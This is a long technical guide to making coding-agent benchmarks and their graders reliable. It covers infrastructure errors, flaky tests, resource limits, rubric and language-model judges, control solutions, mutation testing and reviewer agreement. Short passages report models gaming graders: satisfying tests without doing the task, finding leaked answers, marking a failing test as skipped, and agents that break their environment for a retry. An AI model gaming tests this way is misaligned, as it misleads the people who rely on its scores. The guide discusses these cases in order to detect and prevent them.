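Suppose models A and B can each solve 60 of 100 tasks. While B's programs are being graded, the disk fills up and a random 20 of the 100 containers never start. If the harness counts those as failures, B scores about 48% and seems much worse than A. If it labels them as infrastructure errors, the experimenter can free disk space, grade the 20 programs again and get B's correct score of 60%.

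Dropping the 20 programs would also give about 60% here, but only because the crashes were random. If the containers had crashed because B's programs used too much memory, dropping those programs would remove many of B's real failures and make its score too high.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. About 27% of the runs they collected had ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashed containers and interrupted connections to the model. At that rate, a model that would otherwise solve 60% of tasks would score 44% if the harness counted every such error as a failed attempt.

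Some experimenters leave out the tasks that cause trouble. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its published score would be 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Failures that look the same can have different causes. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where models manage a simulated supply chain, the harness treated a failed call to a model as a decision to order nothing and recorded a rule violation. One model's eight failures came from exceeding a limit of 20 requests per minute, and they disappeared when the harness slowed down. In a later round, DeepSeek failed seven times because it used all 12,000 tokens it was allowed on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The harness caused the rate-limit failures, while the model was at least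 partly responsible for running out of tokens.

The rule in *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage servers and networks, depends on when the failure happens. The harness retries anything that breaks before the agent starts, without scoring it. After that, every attempt counts, so an agent cannot earn a second try by breaking its own environment. Adding the grader's own faults gives a workable set of categories:

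| What happened | Record it as | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The environment failed before the attempt began | Infrastructure error | Run the attempt again |
| The program failed a test | Failure | Nothing |
| The agent ran out of time | Timeout | Grade the work it left behind |
| The agent broke its own environment | Failure | Nothing |
| The grader crashed or misread its log | Infrastructure error | Repair the grader and grade the saved program again |
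| The program exceeded a memory or time limit during grading | Limit exceeded | Check whether the reference solution fits comfortably within the limit |

### Tests that pass and fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Typical causes are timing, random numbers and services outside the test. When a patch must pass every test, even rare flakiness adds up. If a task has 200 required tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch will fail the task 18% of the time.

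On a well-screened benchmark, verdicts can vary very little when the same code is graded again. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, took 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and keeps the versions that score well. They graded each saved patch three times, and the verdict varied for only two, both from the same task.

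Running the agent again changes scores much more than grading the same patches again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. So an experimenter who sees scores change between runs should regrade the same saved patches before blaming the tests.

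Rerunning only the failures biases the results towards passes. One patch that Ding and colleagues used as a known failure passed one of its nine runs. A harness that retries each patch until it passes would eventually accept it. It is fairer to choose the number of runs in advance and take the majority verdict for every patch.

### Memory, processors and time

An agent needs memory and processor time to work, so resource limits can change its score before grading starts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The success rates under these two settings differed by 6 percentage points, and the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% under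 the strictest to 0.5% under the loosest.

The gain came partly from fewer infrastructure errors and partly from methods that only became possible with more memory. Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Dropping those attempts would therefore have inflated the score. Above three times, the extra memory let the agent do things like install large libraries, and the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

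Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container is killed, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings match.

Processing power seems to matter less once the code is written. Ding and colleagues graded the same patches with four processors and with a quarter of one, and the majority verdict changed only in the two cases that were already unstable. Their time limit was generous enough that no run timed out, and a shorter limit could give a different result.

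Time limits on agents have a larger effect. In the runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed, more than half of the failures were timeouts. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex software than in Terminus-2, a simpler agent program. Most of that gap closed when the limit was 32 times as long, so it mainly reflected a difference in speed.

A run that times out may still have produced correct code. When Dan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on their revised SWE-bench Pro, 78 of 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those had already produced a patch that passed. Scoring every timeout as zero would have lowered the model's result from 94.9% to about 85%. On Terminal-Bench, only 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed, so the size of this error depends on the tasks.

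### Changing dependencies and missing networks

A task can break after its release because a package, website or online service changes. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks had drifted in this way, even though its creators had reviewed the tasks carefully. Drift can also make a grader too lenient. In the overfull-hbox task, a broken environment left the grader without the reference answer, so it accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

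When Ding and colleagues graded patches repeatedly on their first machine, 23 verdicts (1.2%) disagreed with the recorded verdict every time. Nine came from tests that need a web page, which their isolated containers could not reach. Seven came from a later change to the list of required tests. The last seven had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. When they used rebuilt versions of the containers, 16 majority verdicts changed. The same agent version still came first, but it led by 13 tasks, and a closer ranking might not hold.

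Cutting off the network keeps packages from changing and stops agents from downloading the answer, but it can also reject correct patches. Some graders save the packages the reference solution needs and then work offline. Ding and colleagues rebuilt one such system and tested it on 11 tasks they expected to cause trouble. The reference solution passed all 11, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they used packages or versions that the reference did not. All six passed once their own packages were available. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how often this happens.

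### Misread logs and leftover files

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in how SWE-bench extracts results from test logs. In one Django task, a test's name and description were on separate lines, and the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. An improved parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

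A faulty harness can also fail every agent. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) reports that all eight agents evaluated on one SWE-bench task passed every test, but the benchmark marked them unsuccessful. Every agent failed two other tasks because the tests could not be set up or collected. When no agent solves a task, it is worth reading one log before concluding that the task is hard.

Dan and colleagues found several faults in the grading system of SWE-bench Pro. One test tool started up to 128 parallel workers for small test files, crashed and reported that no tests had run, so the team capped it at four workers on 239 tasks. In 44 runs, the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, so the grader could not install the tests. Old compiled Python files sometimes made the grader run the original code instead of the repaired version.

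Models also sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, or find the published answer. Dan and colleagues cite another group's repair of SWE-bench Pro, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes.

### Checks before a large run

1. **Run the reference solution of every task many times.** Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wrote their own scorer for SWE-bench tasks and first tried it on 50 patches that they knew were correct. It failed 23 of them, for five different reasons. Repetition matters because a task that fails at random 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of showing it in three runs, and a 40% chance in ten. Add a few correct solutions that use other packages, since the reference solution cannot expose every fault.
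2. **Submit an empty answer to every task.** It should always fail. If it passes, the tests may not be running, or may not check the requested change. Dan and colleagues released their 642 tasks only after every reference solution had passed and every empty patch had failed.
3. **Grade the same saved programs one at a time, then at full load.** Any verdict that changes points to shared files, too many workers or limits that are too tight. TLC's directory conflicts would probably have shown up here.
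4. **Pin every version and publish the settings.** This includes the container image, packages, test lists and the grader itself. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives a good example of published settings: 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task, and 100 minutes each for the agent and the grader.
5. **Save every program, log and error code.** Ding and colleagues could regrade the Darwin Gödel Machine's 6,006 evaluations from its saved logs without running a single test. They reproduced 5,999 of the verdicts and traced the other seven to one task whose list of required tests had changed.

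## What executable checks leave out: human reviewers and language-model judges

Suppose a model repairs `largest` correctly by starting `best` at the first number in the list. The same patch reformats forty other functions in the file, adds a helper that duplicates one the project already has, and changes a shared setting that no test covers. Every test passes, and a program verifier would accept the function too, because the specification covers only its result, but a maintainer would probably reject the patch as submitted.

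Tests and proofs rarely check whether code is readable, whether it fits the rest of the project, whether it changes more than it needs to, or how it affects code that no test runs. Experimenters need human reviewers or a language-model judge to grade these qualities.

### What maintainers did with patches that passed

METR's March 2026 study measured how much this matters. It used patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

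Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench grader. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and accepted them or asked for changes. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests but not who had written them. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

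METR mixed these with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that baseline, so a model with 34% would score 50%.

The maintainers' scores averaged 35 points below the grader's before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model solved about 58% of the tasks according to the grader and 23% according to the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

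The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the unacceptable patches were faulty only in quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

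METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. In a small check, the maintainers found a 3.7% rate of wrong rejections. Correcting for this hardly changed the results, although the patches they checked were not a random sample.

The study has other limits. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks their projects normally run. Their scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is no evidence of a trend.

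The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, of which 32 were accepted. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 points at the low end and 29 at the high end. The gap is therefore too large to be explained by error in the baseline, but the single figure of 24 points overstates how precisely it is known.

### An error of the grader or a different question

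If a patch passes the tests without fixing the reported bug, accepting it is a grading error, known as a false accept. Accepting an ugly patch that does fix the bug is not an error, because SWE-bench is meant to measure only whether the bug is gone.

Maintainers would have accepted about 40 of 100 AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 of 100 human patches. Wrong behaviour and other problems both contribute to this gap, and their shares can be roughly estimated. The stronger tests of Yu and colleagues rejected 15 to 20% of passing patches, though these came from a different set of agents. If maintainers rejected that share of the AI patches and accepted the rest at the same rate as human patches, they would accept between 54 and 58 of 100. Wrong behaviour would then explain between a third and a half of the gap, and the rest would come from poor quality, needless changes and harm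 that even the stronger tests miss.

Merge decisions also depend on things other than code quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes on GitHub, in which the author's history with the project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, in which a merge was weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. METR removed most of the first problem by hiding the authors' names, but an experimenter who counts merges in real projects has to deal with both.

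"Passes the tests" and "would be merged" are therefore best reported as two separate results. Neither can stand in for the other.

### Grading by rubric

Having maintainers review code is expensive, and maintainers disagree with one another. A rubric is meant to record their judgement once, as a list of criteria that a machine can apply to every submission.

FrontierCode is a rubric benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. A program checks whatever it can, and a language model grades the rest:

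| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The requested behaviour works | Hidden tests |
| The project still builds and meets its style rules | The project's own commands |
| The model wrote useful tests | The model's tests must fail on the old code |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a language model's check |
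| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model reads the patch against a written question |

Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies. A patch that meets every blocking criterion but misses style criteria worth 30% of the weight scores 0.7.

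This makes averages hard to interpret. A model could score 45% by writing perfect patches for 45% of the tasks, or by writing acceptable patches that score 0.7 each for about 65% of them. The separate pass rate, which counts patches that meet all the blocking criteria, distinguishes these cases. Cognition also reports each model at the reasoning setting where it scored best, which slightly inflates every model's score.

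Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) came out in October with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version.

One task from the first version shows how much a grade depends on who writes the rubric. The model had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the standard error stream. The output is identical for now, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, these warnings would be split between two places. Under the rubric, this is a blocking fault. The objection is reasonable, but the rubric consistently applies one person's standard, and another maintainer might have asked for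 a change later or let it pass, as the split verdicts on METR's human patches suggest.

To find gaps, the task author writes a lazy or wrong solution that should fail and an unusual correct one that should pass. The author also writes four solutions meant to land at different points on the scale. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind. Outsiders cannot check which description is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists the scores, but they come from Cognition and are not an independent measurement.

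### Tests that adapt to the submission

Another company, Snorkel AI, built Senior SWE-Bench with university researchers. One of its tasks is to change Harbor, a framework for running evaluations, so that an evaluation task can have several steps. The original programmer put the steps in a folder named `steps`. A model might name the folder `phases`, and a fixed test would then fail a working solution.

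Instead, an expert writes a recipe for checking that the steps run in order and that their scores combine correctly. A validation agent reads the submitted patch, finds that the folder is called `phases`, and writes a script that follows the recipe with that name. A second model reviews the script and can ask for changes. It can also throw out the trial if the agent seems to be helping the solution pass. The final script runs like any other test, without a model.

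Snorkel AI runs this process repeatedly on the reference solution, which must always pass, and on an empty one, which must always fail. Its first attempt, which gave a strong coding agent a single prompt asking for tests, produced many kinds of mistakes. For its more open-ended tasks, FrontierCode similarly has a model edit the tests, or sometimes the submitted code, to make the two compatible. Such edits could also hide a real bug, which Snorkel AI's two trial solutions would not reveal but a few plausible wrong solutions would.

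To count as a "tasteful solve", a submission must pass the tests and then several quality checks, including a limit on bloat and two ratings of at least 3 out of 5 from a judge model. The ratings compare the code with the project's habits and with an expert's solution. The threshold is low, roughly anything better than a D, but many submissions that pass the tests still fail the quality checks. In Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 passed the tests in 41.1% of runs, but passed both the tests and the quality checks in only 16.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the tests more often (44.2%) but had fewer tasteful solves (14.7%). Because the quality checks reverse the order of these two models, the reliability of judge models matters.

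### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge is an ordinary language model with instructions, some material to read and a fixed format for its answer. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave judges only the issue and the patch and asked for "resolved" or "not resolved" with a probability. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave judges the whole project with the patch applied. These judges could run commands and write their own tests, but could not see the hidden tests or the official fix. Their instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to mention style problems only as comments. A missing or unreadable verdict counted as not accepting the patch.

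Small details of the answer format affect accuracy. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models judged modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. When the answer form put the verdict before the reason, some models gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts. One called a module correct and then explained why it was buggy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, but asking for it afterward did not help. Models that already reason at length gained little.

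### How often judges are right

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight models as judges of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best model often got correctness wrong. Newer models do much better on short code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an older study by Jin and Chen with six current models. Under the original scoring, the older judges rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, and the newer ones rejected 20.3%.

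The table compares four studies from autumn 2026. The first two rows cover short, self-contained code, and the last two cover patches to large projects.

| Study | What the judge saw | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag, short Python and Java programs, verdict only | Task and code | 1.0% | 10.6%, or 3.7% with corrected labels |
| Mahmud, Verilog modules | Specification and code | At most 3.5% for 11 of 12 models | 2 to 59% |
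| Li, SWE-bench Verified patches | Issue and patch | 40 to 66% (medians) | 10 to 22% (medians) |
| Shen and colleagues, Django patches that had passed the tests | Issue, whole project, ability to run code | 45 to 78% | 6 to 20% |

On short code, judges rarely miss a bug but often reject correct work, sometimes because they apply a requirement that the task doesn't include. On patches to large projects, they accept about half or more of the wrong ones, probably because a wrong patch often leaves out something that the judge would have to look for elsewhere, whereas the judge can see everything relevant to a short function. The patches in the last row were also unusually hard to judge, since the obviously wrong ones had already failed the tests.

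Raising the effort setting from low to medium cut the share of wrong patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted from 67% to 47%, but high effort lowered it only to 45%. The model rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting, and each review cost between 4 and 12 cents. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses AI reviewers to check code.

The labels in these studies are also uncertain. Shen and colleagues checked the labels with a model, which flagged 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong because the issue may not require what the failing test demands. Some of the judges' false accepts may therefore have been right. Farrag examined the judges' rejections and found that 39 programs labeled correct were faulty. A judge had named the actual fault in 29 of them. Correcting such labels lowered the false reject rate from 10.6% to 3.7%.

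Asking judges to explain a rejection and propose a fix raised false rejects by 5.4 points, or 2.2 with corrected labels. But when a judge correctly rejected a faulty program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Asking for explanations and fixes therefore suits a programmer who wants help, but not an experimenter who only wants a score.

### What sways a judge besides the code

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested how language-model judges choose the better of two pieces of code when only the notes around the code change. Some notes said that one answer came from a well-known model, that 90% of developers preferred its style, or that it was a refined version of the other. Another praised an answer's formatting and "engaging trivia", which lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%. The two other judges were small open models,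 so the effects may differ in size for the strongest models of late 2026.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that judges rated code more favourably when its variable names were longer, even when the names were random letters. Position also affects judgments. When Mahmud showed Llama 3.3 a correct and a buggy module side by side, the model changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs after the two modules swapped places. Experimenters can remove author names, comments and claims of success before judging, and can show each pair in both orders.

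A model's memory of the official fixes is harder to remove. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official Django fixes from the issue text alone. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where it seemed to rely on such memories, and 46% in the others. Differences in patch difficulty could also explain this gap.

Asking the same judge several times does little to fix these problems. Mahmud collected five answers per module from three models, and all five agreed on 93 to 94% of the modules. The majority vote was no more accurate than a single answer. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, no verdict changed.

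### When a judge adds information

A language-model judge is most useful on a narrow question that no program can answer. For *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether one code change directly repaired an earlier one. On changes written by agents, its agreement with a person was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people had reached 0.77 with each other.

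Language-model judges should not be used for checks that a program can do. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared its judge with 292 human labels and found no false accepts, although the judge accepted only 64.6% of the good solutions. Yet the judge also accepted four of the five solutions that failed a simple parsing check.

Whether to add a judge after the tests depends on how many wrong programs the tests let through. Suppose 1,000 patches have passed and 167 are wrong, about the share that Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. As the judge, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject 88 of the wrong patches and 48 of the right ones, so wrong verdicts would fall from 167 to 127. If only 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, it would reject 26 of them but also 54 good patches, and wrong verdicts would rise from 50 to 78.

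With these error rates, the judge rejects as many correct patches as wrong ones when about 10% of the passing patches are wrong. The false reject rate rests on two patches out of 35, so this break-even point could be anywhere from 3 to 26%. A benchmark with strong tests passes few wrong patches, so a judge may well make its score worse. A company deciding what to ship might still want one, because a bad patch in its product does more harm than a second look at a good one.

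Results from running the code can improve a judge's verdict, but a failed test is more informative than a passed one. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), when a patch failed a generated test and the failure could be blamed on the patch, rejecting it was right 82% of the time. When a patch passed, accepting it was right only 30% of the time, because one test covers so little. When Farrag showed judges the results of the examples printed in each task, false rejects fell by only 1.5 points, with no clear change once he corrected the labels.

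Language-model judges can also help select which code people review. In *SecProbe* (2026), two judges each rated 353 security patches from 0 to 100, and an expert reviewed the 41 on which they differed by more than 20 points. The expert found 29 of those incomplete, including 8 that had passed the tests. This takes far less expert time than reviewing every patch, but it misses any patch on which both judges made the same mistake.

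Judges are least reliable when comparing two similar models. The judges in Li's study ranked 35 coding agents in roughly the right order, but they accepted more wrong patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a new setup with higher effort, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini rated the new version 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol rated it 9.6 points better. Correcting the judges' scores with error rates measured on the older version made such comparisons worse on average, so any correction needs new labels for patches from both versions.

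## Auditing the grader against known answers

The surest way to measure a grader's error rate is to run it on programs already known to be correct or buggy. Farrag did this with the test files from the older study of judge models. Each MBPP test defined a function `check` with three assertions but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 reference solutions and 252 buggy programs. Once Farrag added the call, every buggy program failed, as did 26 of the reference solutions.

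The grader would have scored perfectly in a trial with only reference solutions, but a single wrong program would have exposed the fault. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recommends running a known-wrong program in every session, on the same machine, because a check that nobody has seen fail may not be working.

### Control solutions

Running the reference solution and an empty answer before a large experiment catches a broken harness. It reveals little about tests that run properly but are too weak or too strict. For `largest`, a fuller set of controls would be:

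| Control | Correct verdict | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, which starts at the first number | Pass, in several fresh environments | Broken harness, flaky tests |
| Function that does nothing | Fail | Tests that do not run or check nothing |
| Mutant that starts at −1,000 | Fail | Gaps in the tests |
| Independent solution that sorts a copy of the list and returns the last number | Pass | Tests tied to details of the reference |
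| Buggy function, with the failing test marked "skip" | Fail | Loopholes for cheating |

The last control comes from a real case in *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system that builds coding benchmarks from written descriptions. One check accepted a patch that marked a test as skipped, because no failing test remained.

Mutants can expose gaps even in tests that look finished. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the test author worked without seeing the mutants, and the first usable test suites missed 271 of 1,307 (20.7%). In one task, a server had to admit everybody when its list of allowed addresses was empty, but block outsiders when the list held only address ranges. A mutant with "or" in place of "and" admitted everybody in both cases. The test author had to revise the tests until they caught every mutant. The tests also had to correctly pass or fail one solution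 by a solver who had not seen the reference.

The mutation score, the share of mutants caught, is easy to inflate. A test that fails every program catches every mutant, so *TestSuiteBench* (2026) drops any test that the reference solution fails before counting. The score should also come from the tests that decide the grade. In *CodeAssay*, a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report that their full test suites caught 82.6% of 4,008 mutants, but the hidden tests alone caught 74.8%. Some of the surviving mutants may be equivalent to the reference, so both scores are lower bounds on the share of faulty mutants caught. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for hardware design, requires 95%, but the tests for one of its tasks later caught only 43 of 46 mutants. Whatever the threshold, someone should read the surviving mutants, because each one is either equivalent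 to the reference or shows that a test is missing.

Security graders need two more controls. A program that refuses every request withstands every attack, so *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) checks that its functional tests reject such programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also requires a vulnerable mutant that still works. The mutant must fail at least one security test, and because the vulnerability is its only flaw, the failure can be attributed to it.

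### ProgramBench and its successor

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and asks it to write a replacement. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite. Another agent writes the hidden tests by running the original program and recording what it does.

Yang and colleagues keep a test only if the original program passes it every time and a dummy program fails it. A script also looks for weak assertions, such as one that checks only that the program exits without an error, and the agent has to rewrite them. The script cut the share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted those that remained. Four strong models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking did not change.

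An audit of all 200 tasks for tests that were too strict found none that used an option missing from the documentation. In five tasks the output could have depended on details such as rounding, but the audit found no test that checked those details. It did miss some tests that were too strict. *TestSuiteBench* reused the tests and had to repair some that expected a crash in a specific line.

ProgramBench lacks an independent correct solution. No person has rebuilt any of the programs under the benchmark's rules, and none of the nine models passed every test on any task. Yang and colleagues argue that the tasks are solvable because the agent can run the original program on any input. This access makes each test fair by itself, but it does not show that anyone could discover all the behaviour covered by a typical task's 770 tests. Having a programmer rebuild two or three of the smallest programs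 would be an inexpensive way to check.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* applies more checks to a new set of 50 tasks. Five models make up to 15 separate attempts to write tests for each program. Tests must pass on the original, fail on the dummy and give stable results. Vetto then removes duplicate tests, which would otherwise give one behaviour several times the weight of another. Some agents inspect the tasks, others repair them, and others try to cheat. People settle unclear cases and make the final decision.

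### Drawing the sample for a manual audit

Controls contain only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn how often the grader errs on programs that models really write, people have to read some of them:

1. Sort the programs by model and by verdict, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Remove the verdict, the test log and the model's name, and shuffle the samples together.
3. Give each program to at least two reviewers, who work alone from a written definition of "correct" and may answer "cannot tell".
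4. Measure how often the reviewers agree, then let them discuss the rest.
5. Compare the settled labels with the grader's verdicts, group by group.

An audit needs to check both accepted and rejected programs to find both false accepts and false rejects, which can cancel out in the overall pass rate. For *CodeAssay*, a researcher who had not written the tasks tried to break each one and found defects in 87 of the first 138. In 59 of these, the tests let a wrong program pass, and in 28 they required something the description did not mention. When Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 stored programs after the repairs, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The pass rate across all models barely changed, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

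Reviewers should not know the grader's verdict, because somebody who knows that a program failed will keep looking until a fault turns up. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had two programmers examine 812 repairs of Java bugs with the test results in front of them. This suited their aim of explaining the failures, but it would bias an audit of the tests. The researchers sampled 87 to 94 repairs for each combination of model and task, without separating accepted from rejected ones. At the study's lowest pass rate, 21%, a random sample of 90 contains only about 19 accepted repairs.

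With nine models, two verdicts and two reviewers, auditing 100 programs per group takes 3,600 readings, or 600 hours at ten minutes each. Computers can do part of this work. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a comparison of program repair tools, re-ran 100 random accepted patches and 160 recorded failures, and re-running the failures took only 2.3 hours of computing. It also searched the recorded failures for exact copies of the developer's own fix. Each copy points to a probable grading error, and no reviewer has to read any code to find it.

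### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 programs:

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| **A: wrong** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 85 programs, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If A called 75% of programs correct and B 80%, each without reading them, both would say "correct" for 60% and "wrong" for 5%, and so agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers cover:

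κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) notes that kappa falls sharply when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose reviewers A and B both call 85 of 100 programs correct, only A calls another 5 correct, and only B calls the remaining 10 correct. They agree on 85%, but chance agreement is 86%, so kappa is −0.07. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.067. The study therefore adds an adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2Pₒ − 1. This is 0.70 for both invented cases, although in the second the reviewers never agreed that a program was wrong. It is best to publish the whole table. Drawing equal numbers of accepted and rejected programs also helps, because it usually makes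 the labels more balanced.

A low kappa can mean that the reviewers have different ideas of what is correct. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five experts judged whether reported gaps between a specification and its code were genuine. They were unanimous on only 6 of 18 gaps (kappa 0.13), partly because they disagreed about which behaviour the specification should keep. A clearer definition of correctness might fix that, but adding reviewers would not.

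Disputed programs deserve their own label. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people had to discuss 34 of 115 patches before they agreed, and those 34 included 14 of the judge model's 22 false accepts. An auditor can compute the error rate twice, counting the disputed programs first as correct and then as wrong, and report the range.

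### One set of errors, two percentages

The top agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2% when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests. Out of 500 tasks, that is a fall from 394 to 311:

| | Original tests pass | Original tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch is right** | 311 | 0 | 311 |
| **Patch is wrong** | 83 | 106 | 189 |
| **Total** | 394 | 106 | 500 |

The original tests accepted 394 patches, of which 83 (21%) were wrong. This rate matters to someone who wants to use the accepted patches. The same 83 make up 44% of the 189 tasks that the agent had not solved, which is the relevant rate for judging how well the tests catch wrong patches.

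The 21% depends heavily on how good the agent is. If a weak agent solved only 100 of the 500 tasks, and the tests again passed 44% of its wrong patches, they would accept 176 wrong patches and 100 right ones. In that case, 64% of the accepted patches would be wrong. An experimenter who quotes an error rate should therefore name the denominator.

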